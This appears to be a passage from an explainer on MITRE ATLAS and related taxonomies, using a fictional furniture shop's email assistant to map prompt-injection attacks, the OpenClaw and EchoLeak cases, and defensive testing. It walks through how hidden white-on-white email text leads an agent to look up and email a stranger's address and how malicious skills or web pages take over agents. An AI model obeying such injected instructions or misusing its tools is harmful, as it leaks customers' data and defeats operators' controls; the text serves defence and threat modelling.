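| Tactic | An attacker's aim at one stage | Execution (AML.TA0005) |
| Technique | A way of achieving that aim | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) |
| Sub-technique | A more specific form of a technique | Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
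| Mitigation | A measure that prevents a technique from working or limits its effect | Validation in agent workflows (AML.M0033) |
| Case study | The steps of one attack or demonstration, matched to techniques | Microsoft's exercise of 2020 |

The data file behind the website, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), stores the links between tactics, techniques and mitigations separately. One link connects prompt injection to the Execution tactic, another connects indirect prompt injection to its parent technique, and others connect mitigations to both. Since October 2021, technique pages have also shown examples from the steps of case studies.

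MITRE defines LLM prompt injection as an adversary crafting malicious prompts that make an LLM act in unintended ways. This is narrower than OWASP's 2026 definition, which also covers accidents such as the forwarded email from the courier.

MITRE ATLAS divides prompt injection into three forms. The first two, direct and indirect injection, match OWASP's division. In the third, triggered injection, a user's action or an event in the victim's environment activates the injected prompt. MITRE lists this form only for agents.

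These forms can overlap, because direct and indirect describe how the text arrives, while triggered describes what activates it. If a supplier plants an instruction in a product sheet, and the instruction takes effect only when a customer asks about returns, the injection is both indirect and triggered. The armchair email is a direct injection but arguably triggered too, because the assistant starts when an email arrives.

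MITRE explains each link to a mitigation separately, and some explanations are more useful than others. For controlled attack testing (AML.M0035), the advice depends on the form of prompt injection. Testers type instructions into the user interface for direct injection, plant them in retrieved content for indirect injection, and leave them where a later event will activate them for triggered injection. For validation, MITRE repeats one sentence for all three forms, stating in effect that validation can prevent prompt injections. Attackers who adapt still get past filters, so it is safer to assume that validation may help than that it stops these attacks.

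The £100 limit in the refund tool's code belongs under a different technique, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), in which an attacker uses an agent's tools.

### The sixteen tactics

The counts below come from the links in the July 2026 release and leave out sub-techniques.

| Tactic | The attacker's aim | Techniques | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target's AI | 8 | ATT&CK |
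| Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs | 10 | ATT&CK |
| Initial Access | Get a first foothold | 7 | ATT&CK |
| AI Model Access | Get some way of using or inspecting the model | 4 | AI only |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 6 | ATT&CK |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold | 9 | ATT&CK |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | 4 | ATT&CK |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | 15 | ATT&CK |
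| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | 7 | ATT&CK |
| Discovery | Explore the AI environment from inside | 9 | ATT&CK |
| Lateral Movement | Reach other systems | 3 | ATT&CK |
| Collection | Gather files and data worth stealing | 4 | ATT&CK |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare the attack on the model | 6 | AI only |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems and direct them | 4 | ATT&CK |
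| Exfiltration | Take data out | 6 | ATT&CK |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | 9 | ATT&CK |

AI Model Access ranges from sending messages to a product that contains a model, as the shop's customers do, to having a complete copy of the model. AI Attack Staging covers preparation such as training a substitute model or crafting data to fool the real one.

These two tactics contain only ten techniques, and much of what is specific to generative AI is under other tactics. Prompt injection is under Execution, and poisoned training data is under Persistence. CyberDefenders argues that the two tactics contain the AI-specific logic of ATLAS, but a security team that already covers ATT&CK and adds only those two would miss these attacks.

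The columns roughly follow the course of an attack, but attackers don't have to follow their order or use them all. AI Attack Staging is the thirteenth column, yet an attacker can do some of that work offline before making any contact with the victim. The armchair fraud involved no techniques from several columns, including Lateral Movement.

Most of the tactics share their names with ATT&CK's, but MITRE rewrote the definitions to refer to AI. CyberDefenders also describes these tactics as reused verbatim, which is true only of the names. Some of the new definitions are too narrow. MITRE defines Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but the tactic includes LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), which covers text in the same colour as its background. Such text can also be meant to evade people, as the white text in the armchair email was meant to get past the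 shop's staff.

The ID numbers don't match either. AML.TA0001 is AI Attack Staging, while ATT&CK's TA0001 is Initial Access, so an analyst who drops the "AML" prefix names the wrong tactic. In April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split Defense Evasion, which MITRE had copied into ATLAS, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The July release of ATLAS still had the old tactic, with a reference to ATT&CK's TA0005. That number now belongs to Stealth alone, according to the security software company SCYTHE. A team that combines the two catalogues has to decide for itself where to put attacks that disable a security tool.

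### Why a technique can serve several tactics

A tactic is the attacker's goal, and a technique is an action the attacker takes to achieve it. The same action can serve different goals, so eight of the 101 techniques in ATLAS are listed under two or three tactics, which is why the tactic counts in the table add up to 111.

AI Agent Tool Invocation serves three tactics. In the furniture shop, an attacker who gets the assistant to call the refund tool has made the shop's software carry out an action (Execution). The attacker has also used a payment system that no customer can call directly (Privilege Escalation). If the tool connects to the accounting system, the attacker may be able to reach that as well (Lateral Movement). An investigator should choose the tactic that fits the attacker's purpose at that step instead of recording all three automatically.

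ATLAS lists jailbreaking under two tactics, because an attacker may want to get round a model's safety rules or to use tools that those rules block.

MITRE has not linked every technique to every tactic that the technique's description suggests. It describes prompt injection as a possible way to gain initial access to an LLM, but links it only to Execution in the ATLAS data. ATLAS lists the route into the application separately, as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), under Initial Access and Persistence. A team looking for prompt injection under Initial Access would have to recognise it by that name.

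### Feasible, demonstrated and realized

Version 5.0.0 introduced a maturity rating that shows how much evidence exists for a technique's use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

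In the July 2026 release, MITRE rates the parent technique, LLM Prompt Injection, and its direct form as realized. It rates the indirect and triggered forms one level lower, as demonstrated. The ratings can differ because the parent technique includes every form, so a single real direct attack shows that criminals use prompt injection without being evidence that they use the indirect form.

A parent technique can also have a higher rating than any of its sub-techniques. For example, phishing is rated "realized" because criminals send ordinary phishing emails every day, while its two AI-assisted forms have lower ratings.

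EchoLeak affected a real product, but nobody is known to have exploited it, so on its own it supports "demonstrated" rather than the level above. The phishing emails that Barracuda described in October 2026, after the July release, are stronger evidence because they came from real attackers. They could justify a higher rating for indirect injection, depending on whether an attempted attack counts as an incident or only a successful one does. The definition leaves this open.

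Some ratings are hard to reconcile with their entries. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted person's voice or face, as merely "feasible". Yet the entry describes extensive campaigns and cites a reported fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. This may be because the top rating, "realized", requires an incident aimed at an AI-enabled system, and these frauds targeted people. But ordinary phishing also targets people and is rated "realized", so the low rating for deepfakes may be a mistake or out of date.

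Maturity is also a poor measure of risk, because it doesn't reflect how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. One technique with the lowest maturity rating is spamming an AI system with chaff data, which includes flooding an agent with actions that people have to review. If the shop made staff approve every refund, an attacker could easily submit a few hundred small claims, hoping that tired reviewers would approve a large one.

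*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the ATLAS website's new maturity filter as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. If the shop filtered for realized entries only, it would miss indirect injection and AI Agent Tool Invocation, two of the entries most relevant to an assistant that reads strangers' emails and pays refunds.

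### How many techniques are there?

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Techniques and sub-techniques together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 112 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | About 101 | About 69 | About 170 |
| 2026.07 (July 2026) | 16 | 101 | 77 | 178 |

The November figures come from MITRE's changelog, as quoted in Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the May figures from CyberDefenders.

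Published totals often mix the last two columns of the table with the third. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) lists 170 techniques, which is about the number in the May release if sub-techniques are included. The catalogue grew by about half in under a year when counted the same way both times, but comparing 170 with the 66 techniques in version 5.0.0 would suggest growth of nearly 160%.

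The highest technique number in the July release is AML.T0115, but the sequence has gaps, so the identifiers can't be used to count the techniques. The file's "format-version: 6.0.0" label refers to how MITRE arranges the data. The release number for its contents is 2026.07.

The number of case studies rose from 33 in version 5.0.0 to 57 in May 2026, including red team demonstrations as well as attacks by criminals. The growth in the number of techniques doesn't measure how fast attackers are inventing new ones, because MITRE can add a technique when someone reports an old attack, when a contributor splits a broad entry into narrower ones, or when an ATT&CK technique also turns up in attacks on AI.

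### New entries for agents

Much of the recent growth concerns agents. For version 5.0.0, MITRE worked with the security company Zenity and added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. They cover several parts of an agent that an attacker can study or misuse:

- An attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory or in a long conversation thread.
- Discovery techniques include finding out which tools an agent has, what knowledge its makers have built into it and what events activate it.
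- Passwords can leak from an agent's configuration or from the documents it retrieves.
- An attacker can change an agent's configuration, or send stolen data out through one of its tools.

The last of these would apply if a hidden line made the shop's assistant email another customer's address to the attacker. The assistant routinely sends email, so the message might not look suspicious to anyone watching the network.

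MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation in that version. The new name better fits cases like the armchair fraud, in which the attacker gets the agent to call a tool but doesn't tamper with the tool itself.

Cunningham and Dotter credit MITRE's Secure AI project, which started in 2024, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. Its contributors include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Companies like these see attacks that outsiders don't. Some also sell security products, which gives them an interest in how the catalogue describes the problem, but readers can use the maturity ratings to see which entries are supported only by research.

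The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and produced its first Rapid Response Report, a faster way of analysing a new incident. Monthly releases suit a field where a new kind of agent can become common within a few months, but they also make old reports harder to interpret because names, ratings and links can change from month to month. The shop should record the release as well as the technique number, as in "AML.T0051.001, ATLAS 2026.07".

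### NIST's taxonomy: goal, knowledge and stage

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), usually called AI 100-2, covers many of the same attacks as ATLAS. It classifies them by what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the model and when in the model's life the attack happens, rather than arranging them as steps.

Attackers aim to make a system unavailable, make it behave wrongly (a violation of integrity), extract private information or, for generative models, misuse the system for purposes its makers forbid. Their knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, to black-box, where they can only send inputs and see the outputs. The main stages are training and deployment.

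| Attack on the furniture shop | NIST stage | NIST goal | Main ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that corrupt the shop's fine-tuning data | Training | Integrity | Persistence |
| A hidden line that triggers a refund | Deployment | Integrity | Execution |
| A hidden line that reveals a stranger's address | Deployment | Privacy | Execution, followed by Exfiltration |
| Emails that run up the shop's bill until the assistant stops | Deployment | Availability | Impact |

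The two hidden lines are examples of the same ATLAS technique, but NIST's scheme puts them under different goals. The corrupted complaints and the refund line share a goal, but the shop has to check its training data for the first and its incoming email for the second.

Knowledge is the least informative of the three for the shop, since a stranger can write any of these emails without knowing which model the shop uses. It matters more in attacks like Microsoft's 2020 exercise, where the red team had to build a copy of the model through queries, a step it could have skipped with the model's files. ATLAS records part of this knowledge under AI Model Access, where Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) is the white-box case.

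NIST's taxonomy is better than ATLAS for deciding what a test should assume, such as whether the testers may see the model's files. ATLAS is better for documenting an incident because it records the order of the attacker's steps, which NIST's categories don't.

### AI as target and AI as instrument

AI is the target when an attack works by making the victim's AI system misbehave, leak information or stop. It is an instrument when the attacker uses AI to carry out part of the attack. An attack can fit both descriptions, only one, or neither.

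| | The attacker works without AI | The attacker uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is on the victim's AI | A person writes the armchair email | A model writes and tests a thousand versions of it |
| The attack is on something else | A thief logs in to the refund screen with a stolen password | A cloned voice persuades an employee to issue a refund |

Each row can be checked by asking whether the attack would still be possible if the victim had no AI. The cloned voice would still work on a shop whose staff answered every email themselves. Calling the supposed manager back on a known number would help prevent this attack, but making the assistant more resistant to injection would not.

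Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as a catalogue of attacks on AI-enabled systems, which puts it in the top row. ATT&CK is the natural catalogue for the bottom row, and its version 20 now covers AI explicitly. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announces AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques for company networks, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The new AI techniques are probably few, because the catalogue for company networks has 227 techniques, a net increase of five on the 222 that SCYTHE counted in version 19, and some of those added may not concern AI.

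Neither catalogue is limited to the threats in its own row. ATLAS includes generating deepfakes and using an LLM to write messages that trick people into giving up their passwords, both of which work on people who have never used AI. An AI system can also be first the target of an attack and then the instrument, as when a hidden line of text makes the shop's assistant send phishing emails to customers. A report should describe these two steps separately, because the shop has to fix the assistant and also warn its customers about the emails.

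The most detailed evidence on AI as an instrument of attack comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which matched the activity of real attackers to ATT&CK. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, while 6.5% had used it to move laterally inside a victim's network. The share of accounts that Anthropic's scoring system rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

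The percentages cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to analyse, so they may not hold for attackers in general. The comparison of skill levels is more useful for judging the classification. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. A beginner can now get a wide range of techniques from a model, so range is a weaker sign of a dangerous attacker than security teams have traditionally assumed.

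Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous. Version 20 of ATT&CK, released four months later, may partly address this by giving some uses of AI their own entries. But a list of techniques still doesn't show whether a person chose each step or a model carried out the whole sequence in a few minutes, which defenders need to know to respond in time.

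## Using ATLAS to model, test and investigate attacks

ATLAS lists the steps that attackers take, but a defender has to put them in order. The furniture shop can do this before an attack to find where to stop it (threat modelling), or afterwards to work out what happened (investigation). It can also run the steps against its own assistant to see whether its defences work (testing).

### The theft of an address as an ATLAS chain

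Suppose the shop's assistant can look up any order and sends its replies through an email tool. An attacker knows another customer's order number, 5377, and wants that customer's home address. The attacker emails a complaint about a lamp they once bought from the shop, with a hidden line asking for the delivery address on order 5377.

The last column of the table shows the effect of changing the application so that the lookup returns only orders placed by the person who sent the email.

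| Step | What happens | ATLAS technique | Tactic | With the restricted lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker asks the assistant ordinary questions and learns that it can look up orders | Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001) | Discovery | Still works |
| 2 | The attacker writes and revises the hidden line | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | Resource Development | Still works |
| 3 | The attacker makes the line white on white | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | Defense Evasion | Still works |
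| 4 | The email arrives and enters the context | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Initial Access | Still works |
| 5 | The model follows the hidden line | LLM Prompt Injection, direct form (AML.T0051) | Execution | Still works |
| 6 | The model calls the order lookup, which no customer can call directly | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Privilege Escalation | Still works |
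| 7 | The lookup returns the address | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) | Collection | The chain breaks here |
| 8 | The assistant emails the address to the attacker | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration | There is no address to send |

The shop can do little about the early steps. According to *LLM Prompt Crafting*, a page in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences, attackers may keep revising a prompt until it works consistently. They can do much of this on another model, where the shop can't see it. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, lists no mitigation for Tool Definitions.

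Step 7 works because an agent can often reach data that its users can't, a danger that MITRE D3FEND's *Data from AI Services* describes. The restricted lookup removes that difference. In ATLAS, the change belongs under AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (AML.M0028).

PromptRiskDB also connects that mitigation to step 8, where the shop might limit the addresses the assistant can write to. That would stop an attacker from sending the data to a second mailbox, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker is a customer and the assistant is supposed to reply to customers.

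A little arithmetic shows why the choice of step matters. Once the email has arrived, the chance that it leaks the address is

*p*₅ × *p*₆ × *p*₇ × *p*₈,

where each *p* is the chance that a step succeeds if the steps before it have succeeded. Suppose the model follows the hidden line 2% of the time, then calls the lookup 90% of the time, the lookup always returns the address, and the assistant sends it 90% of the time. The result is 0.02 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9, or about 1.6%. A model twice as resistant to injection would halve this to 0.8%, and a persistent attacker could keep trying. The restricted lookup sets *p*₇ to zero, and the whole product with it, provided that the code works and the attacker can't fake the sender's address.

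Researchers have carried out similar attacks. PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI* describes an eight-step exercise by the security company Cato Networks. In it, outsiders submitted malicious support tickets, which an AI agent inside the organisation later processed with its own, higher privileges. In June 2025, Zenity extracted an organisation's data through an AI customer service agent's tools.

An attack may also continue beyond the AI system. If the thief uses the stolen address to send the other customer a convincing fake delivery notice, that step is ordinary phishing. Srivastava and colleagues recommend chaining ATLAS techniques for the AI-specific part of an exercise and using ATT&CK for the steps before and after it.

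A real threat model needs many such chains. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft by the community behind the open-source AI agent, combines ATLAS with data flow diagrams. The diagrams matter because ATLAS doesn't show developers where data enters their product. The threat model covers the agent, its login and routing system, its links to messaging services and its marketplace for add-ons. Anyone can propose further attack chains.

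### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

OpenClaw carries out tasks on its users' systems without continuous human oversight. People can message it through services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and extend it with downloadable packages called skills. MITRE (2026) investigated four OpenClaw cases in a report dated 9 February, six days after the latest case.

| Date | What researchers showed |
|---|---|
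| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet. A researcher could read stored credentials through them and take control of the environment in which the agent ran. |
| 26 January | A skill containing a hidden malicious prompt could run code on a user's computer. The researchers exploited flaws in the skill registry to make it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. |
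| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer. An attacker could also change the agent's settings so that it no longer asked for confirmation. |
| 3 February | A web page with hidden instructions could plant more instructions in the agent's later system prompts. The attacker could then keep sending it commands from a distance. |

MITRE matched the steps of each case to ATLAS. It reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but its table doesn't mark which seven. At least two techniques in the table aren't new, because MITRE had added Modify AI Agent Configuration and the poisoning of an agent's memory months earlier, in version 5.0.0.

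"Unique" is also a poor description of the seven entries. MITRE probably means that they were new to the catalogue, not that only OpenClaw was vulnerable to them. One entry, the destruction of data through an agent's tools, could happen to any agent with permission to delete files. In the same paragraph of the report, MITRE calls all the techniques fairly mature because people had already demonstrated or used them elsewhere.

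The case of 3 February involves Command and Control because the attacker keeps directing a compromised agent. Claims that ATLAS lacks a particular tactic may be out of date, so they are worth checking against the current matrix. MITRE dates Command and Control (AML.TA0014) to April 2024 and Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015) to October 2025, so an older article could have correctly said that Lateral Movement was missing. The July 2026 release has counterparts to all 14 tactics that ATT&CK used for company networks before it split Defense Evasion.

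An investigator at the shop would have less information than MITRE did, because criminals don't explain their attacks as researchers do. After the theft of the address, the shop's records might show the email, the lookup and the reply, but they wouldn't show how the attacker prepared the hidden line. The investigator should therefore record steps 4 to 8 as observed and step 2 as inferred. Step 1 would count as observed only if someone could connect the attacker's earlier questions to the theft. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, MITRE's Attack Flow software is meant to help by turning evidence from an incident into a connected sequence.

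### Frequent techniques and chokepoints

MITRE combined the four cases into a graph of attack paths. The most common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls the techniques attackers rely on "chokepoint techniques" because blocking one can stop several attacks.

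A frequent technique isn't always a chokepoint in the stricter sense of a step that every route must pass through. Suppose the shop lists three ways to steal an address:

- A customer's email carries a hidden instruction, and the assistant looks up the order.
- A supplier's product sheet carries the instruction, and the assistant looks up the order.
- A thief logs in to the staff order screen with a stolen password.

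Prompt injection and the tool call are the most frequent techniques, each appearing in two of the three routes. Blocking prompt injection would still leave the third route open. The shop can protect the assistant's lookup as a chokepoint for attacks through the assistant, but it needs a separate defence for staff accounts.

Analysts may also find a chokepoint that no one knows how to block. MITRE's table listed the mitigations for Modify AI Agent Configuration, one of its most common techniques, as "Still Under Investigation". The entries for malicious links and for escaping from the agent's isolated environment had the same note.

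Some of the mitigations it did list would be awkward for the shop. One is to restrict an agent's tools when it handles untrusted data. Every customer's email is untrusted, so a strict version would leave the assistant unable to look up any order. Another is to have a person approve the agent's actions, which would mean an employee approving every lookup. The restricted lookup disrupts the shop much less because honest customers rarely need anyone else's order.

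### Testing a mitigation while building the application

Generative AI guidelines are an ATLAS mitigation that consists of instructions to the model, such as a line in the system prompt telling it to ignore commands in customers' emails. In *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, a paper for the security training organisation SANS, Wilson (2025) argues that automated tests during the build stage can evaluate how well such guidelines protect against prompt injection. Developers call this "shifting left" because it moves testing earlier on the project timeline.

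That conclusion concerns the value of testing and doesn't show that any particular guideline works, so the shop would have to test its own. It could run 300 hostile emails through the application twice, with and without the new line in the system prompt. The test should count requests to the lookup tool, because the model may write a refusal after it has already made the request.

Suppose 90 of the 300 emails trigger a forbidden lookup without the guideline and 15 do with it. The attack success rate has fallen from 30% to 5%, which is an improvement but still far too high if the guideline is the only defence. The shop should also test several hundred honest emails, because a guideline that makes the assistant ignore genuine requests would still do very well in a test containing only attacks.

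Even a perfect score has a limited meaning. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests without a success, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. With ten hostile emails a month, that would be about one successful attack every ten months. The calculation also assumes that the test emails resemble the real ones, and attackers who adapt will try to make their emails different from those tested.

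Automation lets the shop repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, rewords the system prompt or adds a tool, any of which can invalidate earlier results. The restricted lookup needs testing too, but an ordinary software test can check that it refuses to return other people's orders, whatever request the model sends.

### Emulating a whole attack

In attack emulation, defenders reproduce the steps of a known attack against their own systems. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's Secure AI project has produced guidance, best practices and a structure for written attack plans. Its initial scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The team wrote the supporting code as playbooks for Ansible, a tool that runs a list of tasks automatically. Users can choose which model to test.

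That choice would let the shop repeat the same attack before and after changing providers. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code and use plugins to add the scenarios to Caldera, its platform for emulating attackers. Cunningham and Dotter describe what the team built but give no results from using it, so their account doesn't show that it finds more flaws than simpler tests.

Emulation should be better at finding failures between components. The hostile email would pass through the real mailbox, the document search, the model and a copy of the order database with invented customers. The shop could then see whether the lookup refused the request, whether the attempt appeared in the logs and whether anyone responded to the alarm. A test that only sends text to the model can't show any of this.

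A playbook has the same limit as any fixed test, so the shop would still want a tester who is free to change the plan halfway through.

### How a case reaches the catalogue

Researchers and companies can submit case studies through the ATLAS website. According to a copy of the project's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, the site checks each uploaded file against a schema, a set of rules for the file's structure. This kind of check can find missing or badly formatted fields, but a person has to judge whether the attack happened and whether the submitter chose the right techniques.

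Trend Micro, whose own submission became case study AML.CS0028, wrote in 2025 that ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. As a security vendor, the company had an interest in presenting this as a mark of distinction, but the small number does suggest that MITRE is somewhat selective. Trend Micro described its case as the first in ATLAS to document an attack path against AI infrastructure through cloud services and containers, the isolated packages in which companies often run software. A type of attack may therefore be missing from ATLAS because nobody has submitted a good example.

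Victims can also report attacks through an incident sharing scheme that MITRE started in October 2024. Anyone can submit a report, and trusted contributors receive the data in protected and anonymised form. The OpenClaw report directs case studies to the ATLAS team and ongoing incidents to the sharing database.

MITRE can learn from shared incidents which techniques need an entry and which attacks deserve a public case study. Companies are more willing to report incidents confidentially, but outsiders then can't check the evidence or count the cases. If the furniture shop reported its stolen address, other members might learn to restrict their lookups without the public total rising.

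### What the case count implies about likelihood

ATLAS labels its case studies as incidents or exercises, and its total of 57 in May 2026 included both. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference* describes an incident in December 2022, when an unknown actor attacked the machine learning software PyTorch, and a 2019 exercise in which researchers at Brown University targeted OpenAI's GPT-2.

MITRE's OpenClaw report blurs this difference by calling its four cases "critical incidents", although all four came from researchers rather than real adversaries. The one-click flaw has a CVE number, CVE-2026-25253, but according to PromptRiskDB, CISA hasn't listed it among vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Attackers may still have used it undetected. The four cases are evidence of what an attacker could do to OpenClaw, but they provide almost no evidence of how often such attacks happen.

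This weakens Sundar's description of the techniques as the "likeliest". Prompt injection was common among the paths that a few researchers chose to explore and publish. Researchers look for new and striking results, so their work may underrepresent simpler methods that criminals would be content to use, such as logging in with a stolen password.

Expel's *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?* offers some evidence that red teams and real attackers behave differently. The security company sorted its cloud incidents into red team exercises and real attacks and matched both to ATT&CK. Initial access and privilege escalation stood out in the exercises compared with the real attacks. The data come from one company's customers and don't concern attacks on AI models, so they can't provide a correction factor for ATLAS. They do show why analysts shouldn't treat frequencies measured in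 exercises as frequencies in real attacks.

Removing the exercises would help, but the rest still wouldn't give probabilities because ATLAS, like OWASP's LLM list, has no figure for the number of applications in use.

MITRE's report proposes using maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", but one real case is enough for the top rating, so a technique that an attacker used once in 2022 can have the same rating as one that criminals use every day.

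Anthropic's study of banned accounts has a known denominator, which allows a comparison over time. Between the two halves of the study, the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%, according to IT-Online. These figures have the limits already described.

The shop's own email is a better source for estimating its risk. Suppose it searches a year's 120,000 emails for hidden text and finds four attempts to obtain someone's address. At the 1.6% success rate in the earlier example, it would expect about 0.06 leaks a year from attempts like these. The search would miss attacks that don't use hidden text, and the number of attempts could jump after one succeeds. Even with these gaps, the estimate is more useful to the shop than a maturity rating, and the shop can use the ATLAS chain to identify which step each number has to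 describe.

### Listed mitigations and filled-in matrices

The mitigations that ATLAS links to a technique are suggestions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the MITRE centre that runs the Secure AI project, describes mitigations as security concepts and classes of technologies that can prevent a technique from succeeding. A class of technologies has no single success rate because implementations vary; a "guardrail", for example, may be a carefully tested filter or one sentence in the system prompt.

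The number of linked mitigations doesn't show how well an application is protected either. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* lists 11 mitigations for that technique, but the shop could adopt several of them and still let the order lookup access every customer's data. The shop can use the list to identify controls to consider, then run tests like Wilson's to check whether its own implementation works.

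The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) also points out that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls or governance practices, so organisations need other frameworks as well. The report introduces Cisco's own framework, but the point is fair, because ATLAS doesn't specify which employee must restrict the lookup, or by when. The report's criticism of gaps in the coverage of agents is more dated, as MITRE has since added many entries for them. It is still true, as the report says, that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. That reliance makes the entries credible, and threat modellers can compensate for it by adding steps that nobody has yet reported.

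Security teams often colour in a matrix to show which techniques they can prevent or detect. This helps them spot empty columns, but the matrix can easily be mistaken for a measure of protection, because a cell turns green whether its control is strong or nearly useless.

MITRE has seen this problem with ATT&CK. The research centre where Sundar is a director examined 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and found that matching rules to techniques doesn't by itself show how deep or good the detection is. In another case study, on the hacking group Volt Typhoon, the rules covered a high proportion of techniques, which hid the fact that they couldn't detect some ways of carrying those techniques out.

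A percentage would mislead the shop in the same way. If it had some control against 170 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the July release, it could report 96% coverage. The attacker in the worked chain needs only eight of them. The shop could count all eight as covered because it logs its tool calls, filters its incoming email and has a paragraph about confidentiality in the system prompt, but the address would still leak.

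The shop could record more than a colour in each cell. For Data from AI Services, it might record that the lookup returns only the sender's orders, and that it refused all 50 requests for other people's orders when the developers last tested it on 3 November. For LLM Prompt Injection, it might record a 5% success rate in the latest test and a plan that assumes some attacks will succeed.

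## How consistently the categories sort real cases

The furniture shop's notes on its defences will help other companies only if those companies would put the same attack in the same categories. A good classification has a category for every case, leads two people to choose the same one, and helps them decide what to do next.

The OWASP list has only ten categories, so it can't pass the first of these tests, but it is fair to apply the other two. Developers use the list to choose what to work on, so each category should point to a fix. Agreement between readers matters more for a ranked list than for an unranked one. A quarter of the 2026 ranking came from incident records, so if two readers would classify the same record differently, the order of the categories depends partly on who classified the records.

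Since many cases fit several categories, agreement usually means choosing the same set of labels.

### What crosswalks match

OWASP's 2026 edition includes a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one classification to those of another. SC Media reports that it matches the ten risks to nine other frameworks and taxonomies. Cyber Security News names eight of them: ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, two NIST documents on AI risk, and OWASP's own lists for agents and for data security.

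CWE lists flaws, ATLAS lists attackers' actions, and the AI Controls Matrix lists protective measures. A risk can arise from several flaws, each of which can contribute to other risks, so the matches are many-to-many.

Singh and colleagues made a smaller crosswalk between the 2025 edition and CWE. They match prompt injection to five weaknesses, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and they match both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage to CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information. Misinformation has no match because they attribute it to how models generate text, not to a software flaw.

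Someone who follows this crosswalk from system prompt leakage to CWE-200 and back can therefore end up at a different risk. A crosswalk is useful for finding related advice, but it can't reliably convert one company's incident records into another company's categories.

In September 2026 OWASP also released a separate, much larger crosswalk, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. That makes 1,275 combinations of vulnerability and framework to keep up to date, and a change like MITRE's division of Defense Evasion can make some of the matches obsolete.

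### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw that let an outsider extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Under each scheme's definitions, the attack has the following codes.

| Step | OWASP 2026 category | Closest CWE entry | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email reaches a mailbox that Copilot can read | Prompt injection | None needed, since receiving email is normal | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
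| Copilot reads the email while helping an employee and follows the instructions in it | Prompt injection | CWE-1427, on prompts that mix input with instructions | LLM Prompt Injection, indirect form (AML.T0051.001) |
| Copilot collects private data that the employee has permission to see | Sensitive information disclosure | CWE-200, on exposing sensitive information | Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) |
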